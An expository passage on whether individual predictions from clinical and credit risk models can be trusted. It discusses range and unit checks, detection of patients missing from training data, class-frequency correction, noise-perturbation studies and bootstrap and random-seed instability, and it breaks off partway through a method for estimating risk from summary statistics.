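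Even the best detectors stopped at about 0.9. One likely reason is that some features were zero, and multiplying a zero leaves it unchanged.

Researchers still use this test. *Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection via Local Neuroplasticity*, a 2025 paper on a new novelty detector, applied it to the same kind of transformer. The strongest models for tables have since changed again. According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), a technical report on one of the new models, tabular foundation models have overtaken boosted trees on standard small and medium-sized benchmarks. Developers train such a model once, on very many tables. A user then supplies labelled cases, called the context, and the model uses them to predict new cases without further training.

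Some of these models change extreme values before using them. *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (2026) notes that TabPFN-2.5 applies soft clipping, which squeezes extreme values towards a limit. This could prevent the runaway certainty the older networks showed, but it might not help a perturbation test, because clipping would also remove most of the noise the tester adds to an absurd value.

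### Range and unit checks

Meijerink and colleagues suggest that hospitals could deal with abnormal values before they reach the model. Checks for such values are simple, don't require outcome data, and work equally well however sharply the model's predictions change with its inputs. A prediction could look stable despite any of the errors below.

| Error | Check | Why it works |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature of 370 °C instead of 37.0 °C | Physical limits | No living patient has this temperature |
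| Glucose of 99 in a field that expects mmol/L | Unit conversion | 99 is far too high, but 99 ÷ 18 = 5.5 is ordinary, so the value is probably in mg/dL |
| Weight of 180 pounds entered as 180 kg | Comparison with earlier records | The patient weighed 82 kg last month |
| Diastolic blood pressure above systolic | Comparison between fields | Each value is possible, but the pair is not |
| Glasgow coma score of 5 with parts of 4, 5 and 6 | Recalculation | The parts add up to 15 |

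A range check alone would miss the third error, because some people do weigh 180 kg and the limit has to allow it. Other measurements with a wide natural range have the same problem. A glucose of 100 mg/dL mistyped as 1,000 falls within the range seen in diabetic emergencies, whereas a heart rate of 80 mistyped as 800 is obviously wrong.

Unit errors are often easier to confirm than typing errors because the conversion factors between units are known. If a suspicious value becomes ordinary when converted between two common units, the wrong unit is the likely cause. Software should still ask someone to confirm this before converting the value, since a very sick patient may have a strange result that would look ordinary in another unit.

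Limits should be applied to the original measurements rather than the features calculated from them. Ulmer and colleagues turned 14 clinical variables into 588 features. If each limit wrongly flagged 0.2% of correct values, checking 14 independent values would flag about 3% of patients with correct records, while checking 588 would flag 69%. The real figure for 588 features would be lower because features from the same variable overlap, but staff could still face far too many alerts.

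The checks also have to come before any step that clips or standardises the data. Suppose software replaces a temperature of 370 °C with the highest value in the training data, perhaps 42 °C. A later range check would pass the record, and the model would treat the patient as having a dangerous fever. It is better to mark the value as missing until someone has looked at it.

Blank fields need a separate check. In the FDIC's example of an unreported credit limit, a rule that flags accounts without a limit would find the error immediately.

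No simple rule catches every plausible mistake. If staff enter a creatinine of 1.2 mg/dL as 2.1, the value is still within the plausible range and the unit is right. The perturbation test is little help, because a correct value of 2.1 in an otherwise identical record would give the same spread of predictions. Comparing the value with an earlier result from the same patient is more useful, although kidney function can change quickly in intensive care.

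### Patients missing from the training data

Every value in a rare patient's record can be correct and within range. To imitate such patients, Meijerink and colleagues left different groups out of the training data in separate runs: patients with particular diagnoses, women, men, several ethnic groups, patients with planned admissions, and patients with emergency admissions. They then tested whether each measure of uncertainty could distinguish the missing group from ordinary test patients.

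The autoencoder's error was at least slightly higher for every group than for ordinary patients. It did clearly better than the ensembles on sex, ethnicity and type of admission, but had little advantage on new diagnoses. The ensembles performed close to chance for most groups. Their predictions were less certain for emergency patients, as one would hope, but more certain for patients with planned admissions, even though their training data included no such patients.

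The models predicted death very well for patients with planned admissions, so their apparent certainty in this last result was justified. Only 3.4% of this group died, compared with 14.8% of emergency patients. Most patients with planned admissions presumably looked low-risk, so their predictions were far from 0.5 and the models appeared certain. In general, the ensembles were less certain about the groups for which they ranked patients badly. Meijerink and colleagues consider this more important than recognising that a group is new.

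Ulmer and colleagues found a less reassuring pattern. The table shows three of their groups from MIMIC-III and leaves out Bayes by Backprop, which predicted death badly for almost everyone.

| Group left out | Did the uncertainty scores detect it? | AUROC for predicting death |
|---|---|---|
| Newborns | yes | 0.34 to 0.47 |
| Planned admissions | no | 0.86 to 0.88 |
| Emergency admissions | no | 0.71 to 0.75 |

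Newborns were the only group that the models clearly detected, and the predictions for them were worse than guessing, so a warning would have been justified. (The study's selection rules admit only patients aged 18 or over, so it is unclear how newborns entered the data.) The results for emergency patients are worrying because the models ranked them much less accurately than other patients but gave no warning. Ulmer and colleagues point out that a hospital would notice the decline only after treating several such patients, some of whom might be harmed.

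The emergency result probably exaggerates what a hospital would see. Emergency patients made up 87% of the stays, so excluding them left only 2,840 stays for training, with about 97 deaths. In eICU, the emergency group was less than 3% of the size of the training set, and a neural network trained without it still reached 0.82. The two teams also disagree about whether ensembles detect emergency patients in MIMIC-III, even though they used the same database and had two members in common. Meijerink and colleagues gave deaths extra weight during training. This affects which patients have predictions near 0.5 and may explain the difference.

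A model can rank patients well by risk even when they differ from those it was trained on. When Ulmer and colleagues trained ordinary networks on one of two databases and applied them to the other, the AUROC for death was 0.87 in both directions, slightly higher than on patients from the original database. Yet the two sets of records were so different that they hardly overlapped when plotted together. A novelty detector could have correctly flagged every patient from the other database as unfamiliar, even though the models ranked those patients well. The AUROC does not measure whether the predicted risks were well calibrated.

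Meijerink and colleagues encountered the same problem when they set aside the patients the autoencoder scored as most unusual. The AUROC for the remaining patients fell slightly. Some of the most unusual patients were extremely ill, and their deaths were among the easiest to predict.

Later work has not made rare groups much easier to find. Azizmalayeri and colleagues trained models on eICU patients over 70 and tested whether 24 methods could recognise younger ones. All performed close to chance. The methods did better in MIMIC-IV when the training data came only from the cardiovascular intensive care unit and the new patients from other units. The autoencoder reached 0.794 and the transformer's confidence reached 0.776.

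Foundation models also lose some accuracy when the population changes. Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested nine of them on home-equity loans, lead in children's blood and voter turnout. AUROC fell by 0.003 to 0.060, with the largest losses when the models predicted lead levels for children from households at a different level of poverty. These losses are modest, but the study did not test whether anyone could have detected them from the predictions alone.

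Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *CCD*, did test whether three foundation models could detect members of a class missing from their context. They used 14 tables with at least three classes and left a small class out of each context. TabPFN v2's confidence detected the missing class with an average AUROC of only 0.566, compared with 0.742 for distance to the nearest cases in the context. On four tables, the model was so confident about the missing class that the AUROC for confidence was between 0.13 and 0.24.

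New classes are hard to detect partly because data from a new person can look just as unusual. In a table of hand gestures, TabPFN's median confidence was 0.98 for known gestures from people in the context, 0.51 for known gestures from new people, and 0.76 for a gesture type missing from the context. Someone who flagged the least confident cases would mostly have flagged known gestures by new people.

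Wu and colleagues offer a simplified explanation in which the model predicts by weighting the labelled cases near the new one. When the new case is far from all the labelled cases, the weights fade and the prediction returns to the base rate. Like a radial basis function network, such a model would avoid false certainty, but its output would still be flat there. A perturbation test would therefore give a rare patient an average risk and a small spread. Real foundation models are more complicated, and on three of the tables their confidence rose with distance instead.

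### Rare classes that stay stable

Kalita and Singh studied a class that was present but rare in the training data. They used retinal scans in four classes: healthy eyes, two serious eye diseases, and drusen, which are small deposits under the retina. Drusen made up 8.0% of the training images and healthy eyes 47.2%, but the test set had equal numbers of each class. One network had been trained on ordinary photographs, with just the last layer new for this task. It identified only 12% of the drusen scans, and its wrong predictions for the rest were as stable under small image changes as its other predictions.

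Kalita and Singh first considered whether features learned from photographs were unsuitable for retinal scans. They subtracted a model's average combined stability score from its accuracy, which gives a strongly negative gap if many predictions are stable but wrong. For this network, accuracy was 0.629 and the stability score was 0.930, a gap of −0.301. Training the last layer for longer made no difference. Retraining the whole network raised the share of drusen scans it identified to 33% and narrowed the gap to −0.156. A network trained only on retinal scans still had a gap of −0.206, so unsuitable features could not be the whole explanation.

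They then took a set of small photographs in ten classes and deliberately made birds and cats rare, removing most of them from the training data but leaving the test set balanced.

| Bird and cat training images kept | Birds and cats identified | Their label stability | Accuracy over all classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.863 |
| 10% | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.821 |
| 2% | 0.09 | 0.82 | 0.749 |

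With 2% of the images, the network missed nine out of ten birds and cats, yet its predictions for them were only slightly less stable than before. Small changes to a photograph of a cat did not reveal the error, because the rarity of birds and cats had lowered their scores on all images, and the network consistently chose a common class for the noisy copies too.

### Correcting for class frequencies

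A classifier learns how common each class is as well as what it looks like. If a scan is ambiguous, choosing "healthy" is sensible when healthy eyes are six times as common as drusen, but not when the two are equally common. If only the frequencies have changed, and each class still looks the same, a simple correction is available:

corrected score = original score + ln(class's share in the new population / its share in the training data)

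The correction is ln(0.25 / 0.080) = 1.14 for drusen and ln(0.25 / 0.472) = −0.64 for healthy eyes. Together, these multiply the odds of drusen against a healthy eye by 5.9. If a model gives a scan a 20% chance of drusen and an 80% chance of being healthy, the correction raises the chance of drusen to 60%.

Across all the retinal models in this experiment, the correction raised the share of drusen scans identified from 14% to 53% and reduced the average gap by about 40%, from −0.264 to −0.162. In the experiment with birds and cats, at 2% of the images, it reduced the gap from −0.175 to −0.083, close to the −0.060 of the network trained on all the images. Class frequencies therefore explain most of the problem in the bird and cat experiment, where Kalita and Singh created it themselves, but less than half of it in the retinal scans. Kalita and Singh do not explain the rest.

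The correction requires the class frequencies in the new population, which a hospital may not know until outcomes are recorded. Kalita and Singh also estimated these frequencies without labels. They averaged the model's predictions to estimate how common each class is, corrected the predictions with that estimate, and repeated both steps until the estimates stopped changing. This reduced the retinal gap only to −0.224. The method relies on the model's probabilities, so it works less well if they are poor.

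The balanced test set also makes the original model look worse than it would in a clinic where 8% of scans show drusen. On scans with the same class frequencies as the training data, the gap almost disappeared for the fully retrained networks. Correcting towards equal frequencies in such a clinic would find more drusen but also label more healthy eyes as diseased.

A risk model for a yes-or-no outcome can have the same problem. Suppose 5% of patients had the outcome in the model's training data, but 10% have it at a new hospital. Suppose also that patients with the outcome are otherwise similar in both places, as are patients without it. The correction adds 0.75 to everyone's log-odds, so the patient from the worked example should have a risk of 0.205 instead of the predicted 0.109.

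A perturbation test can't reveal this error. The missing 0.75 is the same for the original record and for every noisy copy, so it cancels when the tester compares them. The standard deviation of this patient's log-odds across the noisy copies is 0.27 both before and after the correction, even though the uncorrected risk is only about half of what it should be.

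## Noise tests in published clinical studies

Clinical researchers often add noise to a model's inputs, usually to test whether it still performs well on average. They rarely check whether the patients whose predictions change are the ones the model gets wrong.

*A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare* (Balendran, Beji and colleagues, 2025) covers 274 publications and groups the kinds of robustness they address into eight concepts. The most common, with 142 of 526 entries (27%), was robustness to input perturbations such as random noise, blurred images or outlying measurements.

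Each entry is a combination of medical specialty, type of data, type of model and robustness concept rather than a single study, so a study that added noise to the inputs of both a neural network and a random forest counts twice. The 27% also doesn't measure how often researchers test clinical models with noise, because Balendran and colleagues included only publications about robustness. Their search, run in March 2023, mainly used the words "robust", "noise" and "perturbation", which probably favours studies of noisy inputs.

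Only 82 entries (16%) used clinical data, while 167 used images. The least common concept, with 15 entries (3%), was robustness to imbalanced data, where one class is much rarer than the others. Kalita and Singh found that some wrong predictions in rare classes stayed stable under noise.

### Average performance and individual errors

A noise test could support the claim that a model still performs well overall when its inputs are slightly wrong. It could also support a second claim, that the individual predictions that change most are the most likely to be wrong. Fazilati and colleagues describe robustness analysis in the first sense, as the sensitivity of a model's performance to small, plausible changes in its inputs. A doctor deciding whether to trust one patient's score needs evidence for the second claim. Kalita and Singh tested the second claim on images, and Hamman and colleagues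 tested it on hospital readmissions, but most clinical studies test only the first.

Good average performance under noise does not establish the second claim. If a model's AUROC stays at 0.85, the noise may have barely changed any predictions, or it may have changed many of them by amounts unrelated to their errors.

For a model that predicts yes or no, a reader can learn more if the study reports both the change in accuracy and the flip rate. Every flip either corrects a wrong prediction or spoils a right one. The flip rate is the sum of these two shares, and the change in accuracy is the difference between them, so:

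share of flipped predictions that were originally wrong = ½ × (1 + change in accuracy / flip rate)

Suppose noise flips 10% of predictions and accuracy falls from 90% to 86%. The noise corrected 3% of all predictions and made 7% wrong, so 30% of the flipped predictions were originally wrong, compared with 10% of all predictions. If accuracy had stayed at 90%, half of the flipped predictions would have been originally wrong. Even then, the test might not be worth running, because the model's confidence might already identify the same predictions.

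Many studies report too little for this calculation. *Explainable machine learning-based prediction of early and mid-term postoperative complications* tested models for adolescents with a broken shinbone. Their average AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.71 with 15% noise and 30% missing values combined. *Deep learning pneumoconiosis staging and diagnosis system based on multi-stage joint approach* added blur and noise to images used to diagnose a lung disease caused by dust. The model's outputs remained fairly consistent, and the researchers concluded that it had high stability. Consistency doesn't show that the outputs are accurate, because a model that assigned every image to the same disease stage would also be perfectly consistent.

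Average performance under noise is more useful for choosing between models. *Intervention Efficiency and Perturbation Validation Framework* (2025) proposes making several noisy versions of a validation set, scoring each candidate model on all of them, and combining the scores to pick the most robust model. The method requires known outcomes and does not flag individual patients.

### A walking score for Parkinson's disease

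Lange and colleagues developed a score that measures how treatment changes walking in people with Parkinson's disease. They trained a logistic regression on features from videos of 53 patients, recorded with medication and brain stimulation both off or both on. The score is the model's weighted sum of 23 features, such as how fast the upper spine rotates.

The researchers ran the noise test on 3,591 walks by 266 people in six other datasets. They added normally distributed noise to each feature, with a standard deviation 5% to 50% as large as the feature's own, and repeated this 50 times at each level. The ranking of the noisy scores had a median correlation of 0.91 with the original ranking. In the two datasets with recordings both on and off medication, the average effect of medication remained statistically significant in every repetition.

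This is good evidence that independent measurement errors of this size would not change the study's conclusions about groups. It can't show which walks have the wrong score. The score is a weighted sum and every walk received the same kind of noise, so the expected spread of scores is the same for every walk.

The noise was also independent between features, whereas real errors might be correlated. The two largest weights are +2.09 for the upper spine's rotation speed and −1.83 for the lower spine's, and the two speeds are correlated at 0.89. At the highest noise level, independent errors in these two features would move the log-odds by about 1.4. If the errors had the same correlation as the speeds, they would mostly cancel and move the log-odds by only about 0.5. For other pairs of features, correlated errors could add up instead. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that their noise does not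 imitate the errors that arise when reconstructing a body from a single camera, and call the test a "first-order robustness probe".

Repeated walks by the same person in an unchanged state are more informative about individuals. The researchers used them to estimate how much a score must change between two single walks to exceed measurement error with 95% confidence. The required change ranged from 1.76 to 3.58 standard deviations of the score, depending on the dataset. The average effect of medication was only 0.73 standard deviations in one dataset and 1.24 in the other. Comparing one walk before medication with one after would therefore often fail to show that a particular person had improved, even though the ranking of the whole group withstood heavy noise. Averaging about 20 walks in each state reduced the required change to about 0.80 standard deviations.

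### Does uncertainty rise with noise?

In *Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation*, Keerthana and Hussain (2026) trained a neural network that uses 12 features to assign records to five classes, including sickle-cell disease. They couldn't establish whether the 1,000 records in their public dataset came from real patients.

They measured uncertainty by running the network 100 times with random parts switched off, averaging the probabilities, and calculating the predictive entropy:

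entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p₅ ln p₅)

Entropy is zero if one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum of 1.61 if all five are equally likely. They then added noise to the 150 test records. Such noise produces impossible values for the three yes-or-no features, but they do not mention leaving these out.

| Noise, in standard deviations of each feature | Accuracy | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|
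| 0 | 93.3% | 0.522 |
| 0.25 | 93.3% | 0.548 |
| 0.5 | 92.0% | 0.648 |
| 1 | 69.3% | 0.779 |
| 2 | 59.3% | 0.840 |

Entropy rose with noise, as it should, but it was a poor guide to the loss of accuracy. From no noise to a noise level of 0.5, entropy rose by 0.13 and accuracy fell by about 1 percentage point. From 0.5 to 1, entropy rose by another 0.13, but accuracy fell by 23 points. Someone monitoring average entropy without knowing the outcomes could not have distinguished a harmless change from a serious one.

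The result is also consistent with the intensive-care experiments of Meijerink and colleagues, in which corrupted values made ensembles more certain. Moderate noise in many features can move a record towards other classes, while multiplying one value by 1,000 can move the record far beyond all of them.

Keerthana and Hussain also checked whether the more uncertain predictions were more often wrong. They used only the clean records and measured uncertainty by switching off parts of the network, so the comparison doesn't test whether predictions that change more under noise are more likely to be wrong. They divided the 150 predictions into three equal groups by entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The most uncertain group contained six of the ten errors, the middle group one and the least uncertain group three. If errors were unrelated to entropy, at least six would fall in the most uncertain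 group about 7% of the time, so the evidence for a link is weak. A doctor who reviewed only that group would have missed four errors.

### Wrong and late entries in intensive care

Sung, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Event Prediction Model Considering Time and Input Error Using Electronic Medical Records*, simulated two common problems with hospital records. They trained neural networks on data from more than 20,000 patients in a Korean hospital's intensive care units and tested them at a second hospital. The networks used hourly series of vital signs and laboratory results to predict death, sepsis and acute kidney injury a few hours ahead.

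To imitate wrong entries, the researchers added normally distributed noise to two vital signs over at most 10% of the time series. The noise ranged from a thousandth of each feature's scale to the full scale. To imitate late entries, they deleted up to 10 hours of data for two vital signs and filled the gap with the last recorded value. In both tests, they measured the change in AUROC.

With the largest noise, the AUROC for predicting death fell by 0.0004 for the neural network, 0.073 for boosted trees and 0.270 for logistic regression. (The paper reports that the AUROC "dropped to" these figures, but they must be the sizes of the drops. An AUROC of 0.0004 would mean that the model ranked almost every patient who died below almost every survivor.)

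The neural network had an advantage in this comparison because it still had the uncorrupted hours, whereas the other two models used a single summary value for each vital sign. The result supports using the whole series when a few entries might be wrong. It is less reassuring about a fault that affects every reading, such as a badly calibrated sensor.

Late entries hardly changed any model's AUROC. Sung and colleagues suggest this was because the carried-forward values were close to the missing ones. That is probably true for most patients, but late entries matter most for someone whose blood pressure collapses during the gap, and a few such cases may barely change an average. At the second hospital, 209 intensive-care stays ended in death. If late data caused the model to rank five of these patients below an extra tenth of the survivors, the AUROC would fall by only 5/209 × 0.1, or about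 0.002.

Sung and colleagues conclude that doctors can trust their model more than models that are less robust to such errors. Their results show that the model's ranking of patients held up under the simulated errors. But they didn't report how far individual predictions moved, or whether those that moved were wrong, so a doctor can't use these results to decide which alerts to trust.

### Consistency in cancer imaging

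In *Building reliable radiomic models using image perturbation*, Teng, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured how consistent each patient's predictions were. Radiomics turns a medical image into numerical features, such as the texture of a tumour. The researchers used scans of 298 people with head-and-neck cancer to predict how soon the cancer would spread to other parts of the body.

In one study, researchers made 60 altered versions of each scan. They shifted and rotated the image to imitate a different position in the scanner, added random noise, and slightly deformed the outline of the tumour to imitate disagreement between doctors. These changes are closer to real sources of error than adding the same amount of noise to every feature.

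To measure consistency, they used the intraclass correlation:

consistency = variance between patients / (variance between patients + variance between versions of the same patient)

For the test patients, it was 0.596, so about 40% of the variance in predictions came from the alterations. A patient's prediction typically moved by about 0.8 times the typical difference between patients. The C-index, which measures ranking accuracy much as an AUROC does but takes account of when each event happens, fell from 0.769 on the original test scans to an average of 0.678 on the altered ones.

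Teng and colleagues then rebuilt the model using only features that had stayed consistent across the altered scans. Consistency rose to 0.825, but the C-index on the original test scans fell to 0.641. On the altered scans, the new model's C-index averaged 0.625, also below the first model's 0.678. The test group had only about 90 patients, so the researchers repeated the experiment with many different splits of the data. On average, consistency rose from 0.83 to 0.93 but the C-index stayed at 0.67, so the more stable model was no better at predicting who would relapse sooner.

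Another of their models, which used only consistent features from one type of filtered image, was even more stable. Its consistency was 0.91, which by convention counts as excellent, but its C-index on the test patients was 0.54, barely better than guessing.

The researchers suggest that doctors could use the variation in a patient's predictions to judge that patient's result. They had most of what they needed to test this idea, including 60 altered predictions for each patient and a median follow-up of 43 months. They could have calculated the spread of each patient's predictions and checked whether the model ranked patients with a high spread less accurately, but they reported consistency only for the whole group.

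### Doctors editing heartbeats

*Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (2021) tested whether 11 physicians and 3 medical students could use changes to the input to judge a model. The model, a neural network, sorted single heartbeats from an electrocardiogram into four classes. It was right for 99.6% of normal beats but only about 70% of beats in each of the two rarest classes.

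Each participant used three displays. The first gave the predicted class and its probability, and highlighted the parts of the heartbeat that mattered most to the prediction. The second showed the 50 training heartbeats most similar to the current one, as measured by the network. The third added an editor to the second, so participants could stretch, compress, amplify or dampen all or part of the heartbeat and see how the output changed. Each display came with 12 heartbeats, four of which the model got wrong.

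| Average agreement with the model | Highlighting | Similar heartbeats | Similar heartbeats and editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the model was right | 64% | 70% | 67% |
| When the model was wrong | 73% | 48% | 50% |

Participants accepted fewer wrong predictions when they could see similar heartbeats, without rejecting more correct ones. Adding the editor brought no further improvement, but with so few participants, a small benefit could have gone undetected. Everyone also used the editor last, so practice or tiredness may have affected the result.

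Six participants made several small edits to see how sensitive a prediction was. One felt reassured when the model kept classifying a normal heartbeat as normal. Another became less confident that the model could distinguish two classes after seeing the prediction "switch so quickly". Both treated stability as a sign of reliability, but the researchers did not check whether the predictions that changed were more often wrong.

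Ten participants instead predicted what an edit should do and then tested it. This is better than random noise in one way, because it compares the model with medical knowledge it may lack, but it depends on that knowledge being right. One participant believed that a ventricular beat, which starts in the heart's lower chambers, should be narrow, and so expected the model to call it normal once it was stretched. The prediction changed as expected, and the participant became more confident. But ventricular beats are typically broad, as another participant pointed out, so the editor seems to have reinforced a mistake.

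### Noise tests in banking

Banks rarely publish their model validation results, so most public experiments on credit models are academic. *How Data Quality Affects Machine Learning Models for Credit Risk Assessment* (2025) deliberately corrupted an open dataset and compared ten types of model, including logistic regression and random forests. The models' robustness varied considerably with the type and severity of the corruption. A test that only adds noise is therefore not a reliable guide for a bank that expects missing values.

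*Model Validation Practice in Banking* (2024) describes methods for validating a bank's predictive models. One is to make small changes to the inputs and measure how much the predictions change. The aim is to find models that have fitted chance details of past data, which can make them look accurate on old loans but fail on new ones. Such a model may predict very different risks for two almost identical applicants, and a noise test can reveal this before the outcomes of their loans are known. A model can pass the test and still predict risks that are too low, for example after a recession has raised the default rate among similar borrowers.

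The guide also recommends changing details that should have no effect, such as the formatting of an application. A slightly lower income may rightly raise the predicted risk, but if a different date format raises it, there is a fault in the model or the software that prepares its inputs. The bank can fix that fault without waiting to see who repays.

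## Studies that change the model instead of the input

Researchers can also keep a patient's record fixed, change the model, and see whether the predicted risk changes. They might train on a different sample of patients, use a different random seed, or fit a different type of model. The developers could just as easily have ended up with any of these models, so if a patient's predicted risk varies widely between them, it depends partly on which one the developers happened to build.

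### Why the two tests can disagree

Suppose developers add a rare disease to the model from the worked example, as a yes-or-no feature, and fit the model to 100,000 patients, only five of whom have the disease. All five have an average laboratory value (z = 0), and one has the outcome. Ordinary logistic regression then predicts a risk of 0.2 for a new patient with the disease and an average laboratory value. Suppose this is also the true risk.

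If the developers had drawn another sample with five such patients, there would have been a 33% chance (0.8⁵) that none had the outcome. In that case, the model would have given the new patient a risk near zero. The table compares this patient with the earlier patient with z = 1, who does not have the disease.

| Patient | Predicted risk | Flip rate under input noise | Flip rate under retraining |
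|---|---|---|---|
| z = 1, no rare disease | 0.109 | 36% | almost 0 |
| z = 0, rare disease | 0.2 | 0.1% | 33% |

Repeating the blood test would help with the first patient's decision but not the second's, which needs data on more people with the disease.

For logistic regression, the small-noise formula has a close counterpart for retraining:

spread under retraining ≈ p(1 − p) × √(xᵀVx)

Here x is the patient's list of features, with a 1 at the front for the constant, and V is the covariance matrix of the fitted coefficients across training samples. The square root in this formula grows as the patient's features move away from most of the training data, whereas the one in the small-noise formula was the same for every patient when everyone had equal noise. Retraining can therefore distinguish a typical patient from a rare one with the same predicted risk.

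Retraining can also help reveal a mistyped value, but only if the tester looks at the log-odds. If the developers had fitted the original one-feature model to 500 patients, retraining would typically move the log-odds by 0.20 at the correct value of z = 1 and by 2.3 at the mistyped value of z = 12. Input noise moves them by 0.27 at both values. The retrained models would show little disagreement on the risk scale, because nearly all of them would give the mistyped record a risk above 0.96. Meijerink and colleagues found that logistic regressions fitted to resampled data did not flag corrupted values, but they measured uncertainty from the average risk, so their experiment doesn't show whether disagreement in log-odds would have flagged them.

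### The bootstrap

Developers usually have only one training sample. Riley and Collins (2022), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, recommend imitating new samples with the bootstrap, which draws patients at random from the original sample and allows the same patient to appear more than once. The procedure has five steps:

1. Use the original model to predict the risk of every patient in the training data.
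2. Draw a bootstrap sample of the same size.
3. Build a new model from it, repeating every step of the original development, including any selection of variables.
4. Use the new model to predict the risk of every patient in the original data.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are at least 200 new models.

If p₀ is a patient's original risk and p₁ to p_B are the risks from the B new models, then:

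average change = (|p₁ − p₀| + … + |p_B − p₀|) / B

Riley and Collins call this the mean absolute prediction error, although it measures how much the models disagree, not how far their predictions are from the truth. They also draw an instability plot, with each patient's original risk on the horizontal axis and the B new risks on the vertical axis. If the model is stable, the points lie close to the diagonal.

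The method was tried on data from GUSTO-I, a trial of clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks. Of the 40,830 patients in the dataset, 2,851 (7%) died within 30 days. The models used seven predictors, including age, sex and low blood pressure.

| Model | Patients (deaths) | Average change in risk |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 40,830 (2,851) | 0.0027 |
| Logistic regression | 300 (21) | 0.032 |
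| Logistic regression with a LASSO penalty | 752 (53) | 0.019 |
| Random forest | 752 (53) | 0.044 |
| Random forest with recalibration | 752 (53) | 0.067 |

The LASSO penalty shrinks the coefficients to limit overfitting. Recalibration was meant to correct the risks the forest predicted, but it made them less stable, mainly because the researchers had to set aside some patients for it, which left fewer to build the forest.

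The sample of 752 patients met Riley and Collins's own minimum for this number of predictors, but with the LASSO model, a patient with an original predicted risk of 0.4 could still get a prediction anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.6. Riley and Collins set the minimum to estimate the average risk accurately and limit overfitting, which takes far fewer patients than making individual predictions stable.

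A model can have a good AUROC even when its predictions for individual patients are unstable. Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, repeated the exercise with eight predictors. A model built from only 500 patients had an AUROC of 0.82, slightly higher than the 0.80 of the model built from the full dataset, and 95% of its bootstrap versions scored between 0.77 and 0.82. Yet for a patient with an original risk of 0.2, the bootstrap risks ranged from about 0 to 0.8, compared with 0.15 to 0.25 when the full dataset was used. If the threshold for treatment had been a risk of 0.1, some patients with an original risk of 0.2 would have had a 15% to 20% chance of falling below it under another model.

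A standard formula shows how this kind of instability relates to error. Averaged over possible training samples:

squared error of the predicted risk = variance between models + (average prediction − true risk)²

A patient with a high variance therefore has a large typical error. For one simulated patient with a true risk of 0.5, Riley and Collins found predictions between 0.14 and 0.85 from models trained on 100 patients each. A patient with a low variance can still have a large error if the second term is large. For example, if the outcome has become twice as common since the developers collected their data, all the bootstrap models will underestimate its risk, even if their predictions agree.

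### Randomness in the training itself

Training a neural network normally starts from random weights and works through the patients in a random order, so two runs on identical data can produce different models. When a network is retrained on a new sample, its predictions can therefore change because of this randomness as well as the new patients. In *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, Miller and Blume measured how much of the instability comes from the randomness. They trained each model 100 times on new samples and 100 times on one fixed sample with different random seeds, then compared the predictions for 10,000 test patients.

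They measured the width of the range containing the middle 95% of each patient's predicted risks. The table shows the average width for simulated patients with a true risk between 0.4 and 0.5.

| Model | 500 patients, new samples | 500 patients, new seeds only | 5,000 patients, new samples | 5,000 patients, new seeds only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.260 | 0 | 0.081 | 0 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 0.389 | 0.107 | 0.128 | 0.069 |
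| Network with two hidden layers | 0.491 | 0.137 | 0.154 | 0.093 |

All the models had similar average accuracy. Miller and Blume describe the effect of the seed as comparable to that of resampling the data. This is fair for the two-layer network with 5,000 patients, where changing only the seed produced a range 60% as wide as resampling did. With 500 patients, the range was only 28% as wide, so the choice of patients mattered much more.

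The results also depend on how the developers fit the model. Logistic regression has a single best solution, and the standard method finds it every time, which explains the zeros in the table. Miller and Blume also fitted logistic regression with stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, which adjusts the coefficients using small random batches of patients. With this method and 5,000 patients, the range from seeds alone was 0.105, wider than for the two-layer network. Developers can avoid this variation in logistic regression by using the standard method, and averaging ten training runs of a neural network would cut its range from seeds to about a third of its size.

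One way to explain these ranges to a doctor is to convert them into a number of patients. Thomassen, Hackmann and colleagues proposed this in a 2025 paper that *Effective sample size quantifies uncertainty in individual risk* summarises. If someone estimated a risk p from the share of n similar patients who had the outcome, the variance would be p(1 − p)/n, so:

effective number of similar patients = p(1 − p) / variance between models

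For a risk of 0.45 and models trained on 500 patients, the widths in the table correspond to about 56 similar patients for logistic regression and 16 for the two-layer network. This assumes the predictions are roughly normally distributed.

Miller and Blume simulated their data from a logistic regression, which gave that model an advantage. Real data could contain patterns that only a flexible model can learn. But in the real GUSTO-I data, neural networks again gave more variable risks than logistic regression, with similar average performance. The variation was largest for high-risk patients, whose risks were well above the decision threshold of about 7%, so much of it didn't change the decision.

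Changing a model's random seed can change decisions about patients near a threshold. Miller and Blume define the flip rate as the share of pairs of models that disagree, so if 20 of 100 models put a patient below the threshold, that patient's flip rate is 32%. Changing only the seed gave the two-layer network, trained on 5,000 patients, a flip rate of 11% for simulated patients with a true risk of 0.5 to 0.6, close to the threshold of 0.53.

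Other clinical studies found similar results. In *Instability in clinical risk prediction models using deep learning*, Lopez-Martinez, Yakubovich and colleagues (2022) repeatedly trained the same models on the same health records. Results for individual patients differed significantly, while overall performance stayed stable. In *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026) report that similarly accurate models for deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that usually forms in the leg, gave highly varying predictions for individuals.

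Adding noise to the input can sometimes replace retraining, as it did with Hamman and colleagues' language models, but the case of the patient with the rare disease shows why this won't always work.

### A second estimate from summary statistics

A hospital usually can't retrain a published score such as GRACE, because it doesn't have the original patients' records. Myers, Ng and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying unreliable predictions in clinical risk models*, the study behind the MIT News report, needed only summary statistics from the training data. They calculated a second estimate of each patient's risk and flagged the prediction if the two disagreed:

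unreliability = |second estimate − predicted risk|

They obtained the second estimate as follows:

1. Separate the training patients who died from those who survived, and calculate the means and covariances of the features in each group.
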